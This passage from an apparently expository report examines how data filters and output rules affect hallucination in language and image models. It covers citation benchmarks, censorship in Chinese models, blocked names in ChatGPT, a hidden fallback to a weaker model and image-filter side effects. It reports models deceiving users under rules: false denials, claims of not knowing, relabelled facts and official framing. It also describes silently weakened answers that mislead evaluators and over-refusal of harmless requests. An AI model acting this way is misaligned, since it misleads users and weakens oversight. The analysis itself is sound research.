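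A real conference paper with an accurate label is more useful than a journal article that doesn't exist, but a developer who measured only compliance would still prefer the reasoning models. The rule could let the model reply that it knows of no suitable journal article, or offer a conference paper labeled as such.

### Citations and web search

Requiring citations makes claims easier to check but doesn't ensure that they are true. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming. Another language model wrote two follow-up questions per conversation, and every question came with an instruction to cite sources. For law, research and medicine, a judge model looked up the sources and counted a claim as hallucinated if its source didn't exist or didn't support it. The hallucination rate is the share of claims that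 were hallucinated or, for programming, the share of responses with any invented package, function or similar error.

Web search clearly helped the two models that the researchers tested with and without it:

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
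| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus and lowered it by 29% for GPT-5.2. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse in law and Opus did slightly worse in programming. The paper is from February 2026 and doesn't cover the latest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, so the benefit may be different now. The questions were deliberately difficult, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

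Search was much better at eliminating invented sources than at making claims match real ones. On the research questions, it reduced the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but 51.6% of claims still had unsupported content. In nearly nine-tenths of GPT-5.2's remaining hallucinations, and about three-quarters of Opus's, the reference was sound but the claim about it was not. In one case, the SimpleQA paper was cited correctly, but the benchmark was described as covering knowledge that changes over time, when its answers are supposed to stay the same.

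These errors occurred partly because many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. The judge also made mistakes. It agreed in 87.9% of cases with human labels on whether a source supported a claim, while two human annotators agreed with each other in 92.5%.

Errors could persist through a conversation because the model saw all its earlier answers. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers appeared again later. In the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates generally rose with each turn, so a single-question test would underestimate the problem. The rates fell in programming, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower.

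*HalluHard* doesn't show how much the citation rule helped or harmed, because the researchers didn't run the same conversations without it. The rule may encourage a model to invent a reference when it remembers a fact but not where it came from. A better rule would let the model mark such a claim as unsourced.

In a separate test with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models abstained more often when asked about invented artworks and papers than about real but obscure ones. They suggest that models are more likely to guess about an obscure work because their training data usually contains some trace of it. Tests of a source rule should therefore include obscure real sources as well as invented ones.

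For services that supply their own documents, a developer can require the model to include a short quotation with each claim and have software confirm that the quotation appears in the document. This catches invented quotations with little computation, but a person or a second model still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim. The instruction could read: "Answer from the documents and quote the passage you used. If they contain only part of the answer, give that part and say what is missing. If they contain none of it, write 'The answer is not in the documents'."

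## Rules that forbid a subject

Some rules forbid a subject altogether, so a model may have to output something else even when it could otherwise answer correctly.

### Five responses to a forbidden question

Suppose a manufacturer doesn't let its chatbot discuss product recalls, and a customer asks why the company recalled a kettle. The model learned during training that the handle could melt. It might respond in any of these ways:

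| Response | Example | Is it false? |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | "I'm not allowed to discuss recalls." | No |
| Evasion | "We test every kettle before it leaves the factory." | Not necessarily |
| False denial | "We have never recalled a kettle." | Yes, about the kettle |
| Invented reason | "I have no information about recalls." | Yes, about the model |
| Substituted falsehood | "We had printed the wrong logo on it." | Yes, about the kettle |

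The last three responses are hallucinations, even though a rule caused them. The open refusal is not a hallucination. An evasion can mislead the customer without containing a false sentence. Tests can easily miss the invented reason, because a grader that checks facts about kettles would mark it "not attempted", just as it would mark an honest abstention.

A customer who doesn't know about the handle can't tell the invented reason from real ignorance, or the story about the logo from a correct answer. Even after learning the truth, the customer can't tell whether the falsehood came from a rule or an ordinary wrong guess. The developer needs to know which, because better training data might prevent a wrong guess but wouldn't remove a rule.

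### Political questions in Chinese models

Researchers have studied these responses most closely in Chinese models. According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must use lawful training data and prevent illegal content through screening and retraining, so the law calls for both data filtering and output rules.

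Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five others 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. They drew the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The other five, all GPT or Llama models, refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

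Pan and Xu also counted responses as completely inaccurate if they left out the key parts of the correct answer. The rate was about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, 22% for DeepSeek, and between 6% and 10% for the GPT models. These figures can't count refusals as inaccurate, because BaiChuan's rate would then be at least 60%. If they are percentages of all responses, including refusals, about a third of DeepSeek's substantive answers and a fifth of BaiChuan's were completely inaccurate.

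The inaccuracy rate combines three kinds of response, so it isn't a hallucination rate. The first is fabrication, as when a model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. The second is avoidance. When asked about internet censorship, a model answered that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, and didn't mention the filtering system. The third, which Pan and Xu call refutation, disputes the question itself. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a model replied that no official information in China identified him as one, which may be literally true but reads like a denial.

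The refusal rate has a similar problem. Pan and Xu identified refusals by their short length and by phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot", but their list also includes "I do not know", so some of the refusals may be abstentions. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) describes the same problem in a study of political figures, where some responses marked as refusals only said that the model didn't know the person.

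Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, had people label responses to sensitive questions in Chinese, with 32 responses from each of four small models. A response could have more than one label:

| Model | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasion | Refusal | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% | 34% |
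| GLM-4-9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% | 19% |

Chinese origin doesn't determine how a model responds, since GLM-4 answered most questions accurately and openly refused most of the others. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini stated wrong facts almost as often as Qwen2.5. Small models get many facts wrong anyway, so a wrong fact in an answer to a political question is weak evidence of a political rule.

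### From refusals to approved answers

Newer models may refuse less without becoming more truthful. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine models that can describe images, including four generations of Alibaba's Qwen. They showed the models pictures about politically sensitive topics, or in some trials only named the topic, and collected 21,708 responses. A judge model marked whether each response was a refusal and, separately, whether it promoted the Chinese government's official account (state-aligned framing).

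| Model | Refusals | State-aligned framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

One response in the study described a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square as a military parade, and another called a detention facility a vocational training centre. A search for typical refusal phrases found 73% of the refusals but less than 5% of the state-aligned responses.

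Only some of these responses were hallucinations. Among state-aligned responses that failed a check for accuracy and completeness, 57.0% contained invented or relabelled facts, compared with 12.9% of the other failures. But state-aligned responses were only about 11% of the total, and the other failures were far more numerous. The published shares imply that, in every 100 responses, at most about six were state-aligned and contained invented or relabelled facts, while at least nine others contained such facts. Ordinary errors accounted for more of the fabrication than state-aligned responses did, even though the subjects were chosen for their political sensitivity.

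The exact rates are uncertain. Three human experts labelled a sample of 200 responses, and the main judge identified only 44% of the responses that most of the experts considered state-aligned. Frank found that AI judges erred in the other direction, reporting political evasion two to three times as often as human raters. The trend across the four Qwen generations is more reliable because the same judge graded them all. But the models differ in size and design, and the newer ones gave answers about four times as long, so the judge had more text in which to find official framing.

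Frank's results for Qwen's language models partly support the trend. On 16 questions in Chinese, the refusal rate rose from 6% for Qwen2.5-7B to 25% for Qwen3-8B, then fell to zero for two Qwen3.5 models. The average score for promoting the official account, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 4.33 to 5. With so few questions, one response changes the refusal rate by 6 percentage points.

Approved answers were also common in DeepSeek-R1, an open model released in January 2025. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 English prompts that R1 would not answer normally but that three American models treated as harmless. For 97.3% of these prompts, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a standard positive statement about China. It openly refused the other 2.7%. For example, R1 responded to a prompt about the history of Taiwan's independence movement by stating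 that Taiwan had always belonged to China, with almost nothing about the movement. Because the researchers selected prompts that triggered the restriction, these percentages don't measure how often R1 restricts its answers in general.

### Filtered data or later rules

*Position* (2026) points out that a developer can suppress information by filtering the pretraining data or by adding rules later. A model that never learned a fact may hallucinate an answer, while a model that learned it could answer correctly if the rule changed.

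Some responses suggest whether a restriction comes from the model or from software around it. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek-R1 through the company's online service about 646 topics from articles censored in China. Twelve requests produced no answer, and four of these returned the error message "Content Exists Risk", which appears to come from such software. On another 72 topics, the model's reasoning used key terms from the question but its final answer contained none of them. The model had evidently processed the topic, though this word count would also flag an answer that discussed it in different words. Naseh and colleagues found that restrictions remained when they ran R1 on their own computers, so at least part of the behaviour comes from the model's parameters.

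The Chinese models' higher refusal rate could come from training after pretraining or from the pretraining data. Pan and Xu tried to rule out the data as the whole explanation by asking the same questions in English. The models refused somewhat less often than in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models. They also considered whether different markets or technical resources could explain the gap. On 30 less sensitive questions, Chinese models refused far less often and the gap nearly closed, which would be surprising if the companies had just built more cautious or less capable models.

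I don't think this second test separates the effect of rules from the effect of missing data. Pan and Xu chose the less sensitive topics partly by checking that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, had information about them. A model trained on Chinese websites is also most likely to know about those topics. Pan and Xu acknowledge that decades of censorship have left gaps in the Chinese text available for training, and that their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the only one of the four Chinese models that predates the 2023 rules, had the lowest refusal rate among them, but it also came from an academic project.

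Missing knowledge is a much less likely explanation for the results in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked models for help with lawful political activities, such as organising a petition, and changed only the names of the cities and the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests when they concerned China, 24% when they concerned another country and 29% when the place was fictional. A model that can explain how to organise a petition in Canada has most of the knowledge it needs to do so for Beijing. Four American models also refused 23% of the requests about China and none about other countries, so sensitivity to China isn't unique to Chinese developers' models. Liu and colleagues say they can't tell from their experiment whether the behaviour came from the training data, later training or safety policies.

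Other experiments show more directly that a model can contain knowledge that it doesn't output. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested two Qwen3 models on 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, choosing questions that often produced false answers. The models sometimes answered the same questions correctly, and when asked to judge their own false answers, they labelled many as false. Frank found that GLM-Z1, another Chinese model, answered all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused 19% of a smaller set in Chinese.

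Training data can still make a model's answers differ between languages, because the model may learn one account of an event from English text and another from Chinese text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, ran six studies of how state-controlled media in training data affects models' answers. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page accompanying that work, reports that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in an open training corpus match state-coordinated media, about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* reports signs of censorship in every model tested, and *Position* attributes such effects in Western models to the Chinese text they learned from.

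Training data can explain why a model repeats an official account, especially in Chinese. It poorly explains a fixed apology or an error message, which a model is unlikely to learn from news articles. In cases between these two, outsiders can rarely tell whether training data or an output rule is responsible. Researchers can at least examine an open model's parameters without the company's software around them. With a closed model, users can't see where the model's own behaviour ends and external filtering begins, as *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out.

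The language of a test also affects the results. In Liu and colleagues' study, the Chinese models deflected 23% of the political requests in Chinese, for instance by pointing users to official channels, but only 2% in English. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, found that answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. A developer who tested only in English and counted only refusals would miss much of the restriction.

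### Blocked names and false statements about people

OpenAI has used blocks to deal with false statements about individuals. In 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT ended the conversation when it tried to write the name "David Mayer". The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that OpenAI fixed this but that other names still caused an error, including Brian Hood and the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. OpenAI would not explain why.

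Some of the blocks were probably a response to earlier hallucinations. 404 Media quotes Turley's account of how ChatGPT reported that he had been accused of sexual harassment on a trip that never took place, citing a Washington Post article that didn't exist. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* argues that OpenAI programmed ChatGPT to stop at certain names after it made false statements about people such as Hood. The reason for blocking "David Mayer" is less clear. One theory concerns a theatre historian whom terrorist watch lists had confused with a militant who sometimes used that name.

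Blocking a name prevents a false statement about a person, but it also prevents every true statement about that person and about anyone else with the same name. A user who sees only an error message gets no reason for the refusal and can't tell that a rule exists. The false association may also remain in the model's parameters.

The European privacy group noyb has objected to blocking as a substitute for correction. In April 2024, it complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for noyb's founder (IAPP, 2024). OpenAI said it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. Correction is technically difficult because a language model doesn't store a birthday in one entry that an engineer can edit. Unlearning the wrong date could damage the model's other knowledge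 or cause it to generate another wrong date.

The second complaint concerned a much more harmful falsehood. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. None of this had happened (Fortune, 2025). The answer also contained correct personal details, which noyb's *AI hallucinations* treats as part of the harm because they identify him.

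On 20 March 2025, noyb (2025) filed the complaint with Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority. It accused OpenAI of violating the requirement that personal data be accurate, set out in Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The authority had yet to examine this allegation.

By then ChatGPT no longer repeated the murder story. According to heise online, noyb attributed this to the chatbot's ability to search the web. If that is right, the model itself may be unchanged, and a version without web access might still invent the story. Retrieval has a clear advantage over a block because it gives the user correct information, but only if the search finds an accurate page.

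### Passing a request to a weaker model

A service can pass a forbidden request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it did this with requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that its safeguards flagged, and told the user about the switch. By contrast, Fable 5 itself would answer requests for help with developing advanced language models, but less effectively. According to Anthropic's system card, the document that describes the model and its safeguards, the safeguards for these requests would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

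Researchers objected within hours (Fortune, 2026), partly out of concern that hidden degradation could distort evaluations (WinBuzzer, 2026). Anthropic then apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 (Willison, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

An Anthropic help page describes automated classifiers that check every request to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Most blocked requests can go to a less capable model, but some cannot, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 have similar safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

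These switches can change measured accuracy even though neither model has changed. Suppose a strong model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly and 12% wrongly, and abstains on the rest. A weaker model gets 60% right and 30% wrong. If a classifier flags 200 of 1,000 questions, and these are as hard as the others, the results depend on what the service does with them:

| Treatment of flagged questions | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
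|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model answers | 800 | 120 | 80 | 60% | 68.0 |
| Weaker model answers | 760 | 156 | 84 | 65% | 60.4 |
| Service blocks them | 640 | 96 | 264 | 27% | 54.4 |

With the fallback, users get 36 more wrong answers than they would from the strong model alone. Blocking avoids 24 wrong answers but loses 160 correct ones. In both cases, an evaluator who sees only the final answers would misjudge the strong model.

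When switches between models are visible, an evaluator can separate the two models' answers. In Anthropic's programming interface, a response that falls back to the weaker model contains a marker. But after one switch, the service may send later questions in the same conversation straight to the weaker model, and according to a guide from Anthropic, those responses have no marker. An evaluator who relies on the marker would credit them to the strong model. Starting a new conversation for each question avoids this.

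Evaluators also need to decide whether they are testing a model or a product. In its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3, CAISI turned off the system-level safeguards of the closed American models. That is a sensible way to compare the models' capabilities, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would get a correct answer.

Switches happen more often when the classifier defines the forbidden subject more broadly. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it had started with a very broad biology classifier because a more precise one would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. It later rewrote the classifier's rules to let more harmless requests through. A developer who measures accuracy before and after such a change may see an improvement in biology that doesn't come from any change in the model's knowledge.

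### Refusing openly or substituting silently

Users can tell from an open refusal that they need to look elsewhere. Yang and colleagues argue that fluent official answers remove this signal, and Pan and Xu expect the harm to be greatest for people who know little about the subject. Someone testing a model with a question about Liu Xiaobo already knows who he was, but a student may believe an answer that calls him a Japanese scientist.

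Silent substitution can appeal to developers because it interrupts the conversation less and gives people who want to misuse the model less information about where the limits are. WinBuzzer mentions a related drawback of Anthropic's change, which is that visible safeguards may be easier to probe. They may also produce more false alarms while the classifiers improve.

False alarms are harder to correct when they are hidden. A user who makes a harmless request and gets a deliberately weakened answer will probably blame the model and has no reason to report the classifier's mistake, so the developer loses a useful source of information about over-refusal. Hidden weakening can also introduce false statements, and users who trust the model's usual quality are less likely to check for them.

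Switching to a weaker model and telling the user is a reasonable compromise if that model's answer would still be useful and safe. The notice should name the model so that users can judge how far to trust the answer. If no answer is permitted, a short refusal such as "This service can't discuss that subject" is better than an evasion, and it doesn't have to explain the exact limits. The refusal should not say "I don't know" if the model could have answered correctly.

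## Filters and prompt rules in image models

Developers also filter the training data of image generators and set rules for what these models may show. The effects on hallucination are harder to measure than with text, because a picture contains no sentences to fact-check.

### From noise to picture

Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. During training, software mixes each picture with random noise in many small steps, often a thousand, until only noise is left. At step t the mixture is

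x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where x₀ is the original picture, ε is the noise, and a_t is a number that falls from almost 1 to almost 0. The model receives x_t and learns to predict ε. Suppose a_t is 0.64, a pixel has the value 0.5 and its noise is 1. The mixture is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1. If the model correctly predicts noise of 1, software can recover the pixel: (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, usually guided by the user's prompt.

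Diffusion models can produce outputs that never appeared in the training data. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a small diffusion model on 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. It occasionally generated numbers from the gaps between the clusters. A noisy value just below 1.5 should move down towards 1, and one just above 1.5 should move up towards 2, so the right correction jumps at 1.5. The model learns a smooth curve instead, which pushes values near the middle only weakly, and some of them stay there. When the researchers used the exact corrections instead of the model's predictions, no such values appeared. The values were also rarer with more training examples, more steps or a wider gap between clusters.

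In another test, the training pictures contained triangles, squares and pentagons. Each shape appeared in half the pictures, and never more than once in the same picture. About 5% of the generated pictures had two of the same shape. Aithal and colleagues then trained a model on 5,000 clear photographs of hands against a white background. It still generated some hands with missing fingers and others with six to eight fingers.

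Image models, like language models, can thus make errors even when their training examples contain none. A filter that removes only bad pictures won't prevent such errors. A filter that also removes many good pictures might make the errors more common, because the simple model interpolated more when it had fewer examples. Nobody tested this with pictures of hands, however.

Software can catch some of these errors during generation. The model's noise prediction at each step can be converted into an estimate of the finished picture. Aithal and colleagues found that this estimate fluctuates more when the finished picture will be wrong. They labelled 88 generated hands as correct and 40 as incorrect. Discarding the pictures with the largest fluctuations removed 80% of the incorrect hands and kept 81% of the correct ones, which would leave about 71 correct hands and 8 incorrect ones.

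### What makes a picture false

*MagicMirror* (2025) lists many ways a picture can contradict the real world, including metal with a wood grain, deformed limbs and a mosquito larger than a hand. But if a user asks for a giant mosquito, drawing a normal-sized one would be an error. A grader therefore has to read the prompt first and use the real world as the standard only for details the prompt doesn't specify.

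Aithal and colleagues instead count a picture as a hallucination if it has practically no chance of occurring in the training distribution. This definition works for photographs of hands, but it would also classify a picture of an astronaut riding a whale as a hallucination, even though users want these models to be able to draw such things on request.

The usual quality scores don't detect most of these errors. One of the most common, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the overall statistics of a large set of generated pictures with those of a reference set. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating and Predicting Distorted Human Body Parts for Generated Images* that FID is too coarse to reveal a missing finger or a fused limb.

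### Filtering the training images for DALL·E 2

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how the company removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data of its image generator DALL·E 2. OpenAI trained classifiers on labelled examples and set them to catch nearly every bad picture, even if that meant losing many good ones. It reasoned that a developer can teach a model something new later, but that making the model forget is much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those pictures didn't violate any policy.

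To test the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained one version of an earlier model, GLIDE, on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. The filtered version produced less explicit content, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", it showed almost only men, while the unfiltered version showed more men than women.

Filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the training captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%, which helped explain the result. The ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by only about 9%, so either the drop was much larger among pictures of executives or the model exaggerated it. OpenAI suspected that filtering affected women more because the original data showed them in sexual contexts more often, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

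OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two-thirds of the remaining pictures then show cats, and counting each remaining dog picture twice restores the balance.

For the real dataset, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection. The weight of each picture was

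weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

If the classifier gave an image an 80% probability of being "unfiltered", the image's weight was 0.8/0.2 = 4. OpenAI kept this classifier simple so that it would detect broad categories of images that the filter had made less common, rather than copy the filter's decisions. With the weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" came within about 1% of their original values.

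A test that grades pictures one at a time would miss this problem, because no single picture of a male executive is false. The remedy also can't work for a kind of picture that the filter has removed completely, because none are left to give more weight. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the company relaxed its broad filters for the next model and added narrower ones for content such as graphic sexualisation, which enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against showing women.

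OpenAI also removed near-duplicates, almost a quarter of the dataset, from the DALL·E 2 training data because its earlier models sometimes reproduced training pictures that had many close copies. Some near-duplicates differed in important ways, such as pictures of the same clock showing different times, and OpenAI worried that losing them would harm the model. Human raters slightly preferred the model trained without near-duplicates, and it no longer reproduced training pictures in OpenAI's tests. The raters' general preference doesn't show whether the model could still draw a clock at the requested time.

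### The distorted bodies of Stable Diffusion 3

On 12 June 2024, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, an image generator that anyone could download. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) reported that it consistently produced monstrous figures. According to 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*, users filled a Reddit forum with images of mangled hands and women with upside-down bodies. In *Girl lying on the grass*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user DIOcheng reported that many attempts had failed to produce a normal picture of that scene, although the older Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) drew it very well. Another user replied that the new model was excellent at objects and lettering.

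Stability AI later admitted that the release "didn't fully meet our standards". The failures are therefore well documented, but these reports don't show how common they were, because users chose which pictures to post.

The cause is much less certain. Many users blamed the removal of nude pictures from the training data. Justin Maier, head of the model-sharing site Civitai, also attributed the problem to "safety". *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper that introduced Stable Diffusion 3, confirms that Stability AI filtered out sexually explicit pictures. The theory is plausible, since clothes hide how limbs join the body. But 404 Media could not confirm it, and Stability AI did not respond to the outlet's questions. Techzine called the theory speculation.

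There are several reasons to doubt this. Stability AI also removed near-duplicates and pictures with low aesthetic scores, and either filter could have deleted useful pictures of people in unusual poses. Some users got more accurate bodies by listing adult terms among the things the picture should not contain, which suggests that the model had learned more about anatomy than its worst pictures showed. Aithal and colleagues' experiment with hands also showed that a model can get anatomy wrong even after training on plenty of clear examples.

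The comparison with SDXL doesn't settle the matter either. Maier had earlier said that SDXL drew bodies worse because its training data lacked adult content, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) concludes that Stability AI apparently resumed training on such content with SDXL. SDXL's technical report gives no details, and the two models also differ in design.

In October 2024, Stability AI announced version 3.5 with a picture of a woman lying on grass, as PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* (2024) reported. Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* describes changes to the model's architecture and training but doesn't mention nude pictures, so the improvement is not evidence for or against the theory.

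### A controlled test of filtering

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) came closer to a proper test in *No Safe Dose*. They trained the same image model on datasets with different shares of unsafe pictures, such as those showing nudity, violence or weapons, then gave each version 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them meant to elicit unsafe pictures. A lower FID is better.

| Unsafe pictures in the training data | Unsafe pictures generated | FID |
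|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 28.1 |
| 1.2% (original data) | 20.6% | 27.9 |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.0 |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 27.7 |

Filtering had no measurable effect on FID or on two other general quality scores. This is only weak evidence against the theory about Stable Diffusion 3, because none of these scores specifically measures anatomy. Nude pictures also made up only about 0.3% of the original dataset (27.9% of the unsafe pictures), so removing them could hardly have changed much. Friedrich and colleagues have released their models to researchers, who could use them to generate ordinary pictures of people and count the distorted bodies.

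The filter also prevented only some unsafe output. Even after the researchers removed every training picture that any of four classifiers labeled unsafe, 13.6% of the generated pictures were unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues think the model can compose unsafe scenes from safe parts. If so, filtering whole pictures can't eliminate an unwanted combination while its parts remain in the training data. On harmless prompts, only about 1% of the pictures were unsafe, whatever the training data contained.

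Fine-tuning can undo part of the benefit of filtering. When the researchers took the model trained without unsafe pictures and fine-tuned it on a small set of attractive, entirely safe ones, the share of unsafe pictures it produced rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suspect that the model became better at drawing realistic scenes of every kind. Developers should therefore repeat the tests after fine-tuning, even if the new data look harmless.

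### Anatomy in newer models

Ma and colleagues gave four popular models 500 prompts about people and reported distortions in nearly 50% of the pictures. 404 Media had described errors such as mangled hands as largely solved by 2024, especially in models that users had fine-tuned, but this and other later studies suggest that was premature.

That figure may be much too high, because it comes from an automatic detector. On the detector's own test set, 83% of the pictures it flagged were distorted, and it found 94.5% of all distorted pictures. If about seven in ten test pictures were distorted, as in the full dataset, it must have flagged more than two-fifths of the normal ones. With that many false alarms, the measured rate could be near 50% even for models that draw most bodies correctly.

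Human annotation provides firmer evidence that the errors persist, but not of how often they occur. Annotators for *Agentic Retoucher for Text-To-Image Generation* (2026) marked 27,507 distorted regions in 6,025 pictures, an average of 4.6 per picture. The pictures came from more than 20 models, some of them old, and from a collection made for studying structural faults.

*TerraVis* (October 2026) includes more recent models and describes an automatic judge that checks whether pictures are consistent with the real world. The judge gave a perfect score to a FLUX.2-dev picture of children with distorted hands and arms, while all three human raters gave it the lowest score. In another case, the judge reported faults that apparently didn't exist in a picture the raters considered fully consistent. The raters sometimes disagreed too, and their scores for one picture covered the whole scale from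 1 to 5. Current models can therefore still produce distorted bodies, but these examples don't show how often. Having several people mark specific faults, such as the wrong number of fingers, would be a better way to measure this than asking them for a general score.

### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google suspended its Gemini app's ability to generate pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Users had received pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and the app apparently refused to show white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024).

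Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave Google's explanation. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

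The same output rule can be right for one request and cause a hallucination for another. A rule that varies people's appearance suits "a football player", which leaves appearance open, but it makes a picture of "a German soldier in 1943" historically false, because that prompt largely determines appearance. Raghavan says hallucinations are a known problem with all language models, but he attributes these false pictures to Google's tuning, so adding more historical photographs to the training data might not have prevented them.

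Raghavan doesn't specify whether the tuning changed the model or only the instructions it received. In either case, the rule needed an exception. It could have read, "Vary people's appearance if the request leaves it open. If the request names a group, a person or a historical setting, follow the request." A test should include all these kinds of request and count false pictures separately from refusals. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff better evaluations before future launches. The suspension, like OpenAI's blocks on names, prevented correct output as well as false output.

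### Filtering captions for models that describe pictures

Other models describe pictures in words. They hallucinate when they mention things that aren't there, such as a red blanket on a bare bed. Many learn from captions written by another model, which contain the same kind of error.

Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues (2025), in *OVFact*, developed a filter for such captions that needs no human labels. A language model lists the objects a caption mentions, and image-recognition software looks for each of them in the picture. Precision is the share of mentioned objects that the software finds. The software also searches the picture for 2,792 kinds of object, and recall measures how well the caption covers the ones it finds. The final score combines the two:

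score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detailed caption with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.6 scores 0.69. A short caption with no errors but a recall of 0.3 scores 0.46, so the filter ranks the detailed one higher despite its mistakes.

The researchers applied this to about 100,000 captions written by GPT-4V and trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the best of them. Training on the top 40% raised the model's precision by 3 percentage points compared with training on all the captions, and barely changed its recall. Filtering by precision alone lowered recall, because the model learned to leave more out. People preferred the captions of a model trained on only the top 20% to those of the model trained on the full set 68.2% of the time. They were judging both accuracy and detail, so this isn't a measure of hallucination. But on a separate benchmark with human-labelled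 objects, the filtered models mentioned fewer non-existent objects without covering fewer real ones.

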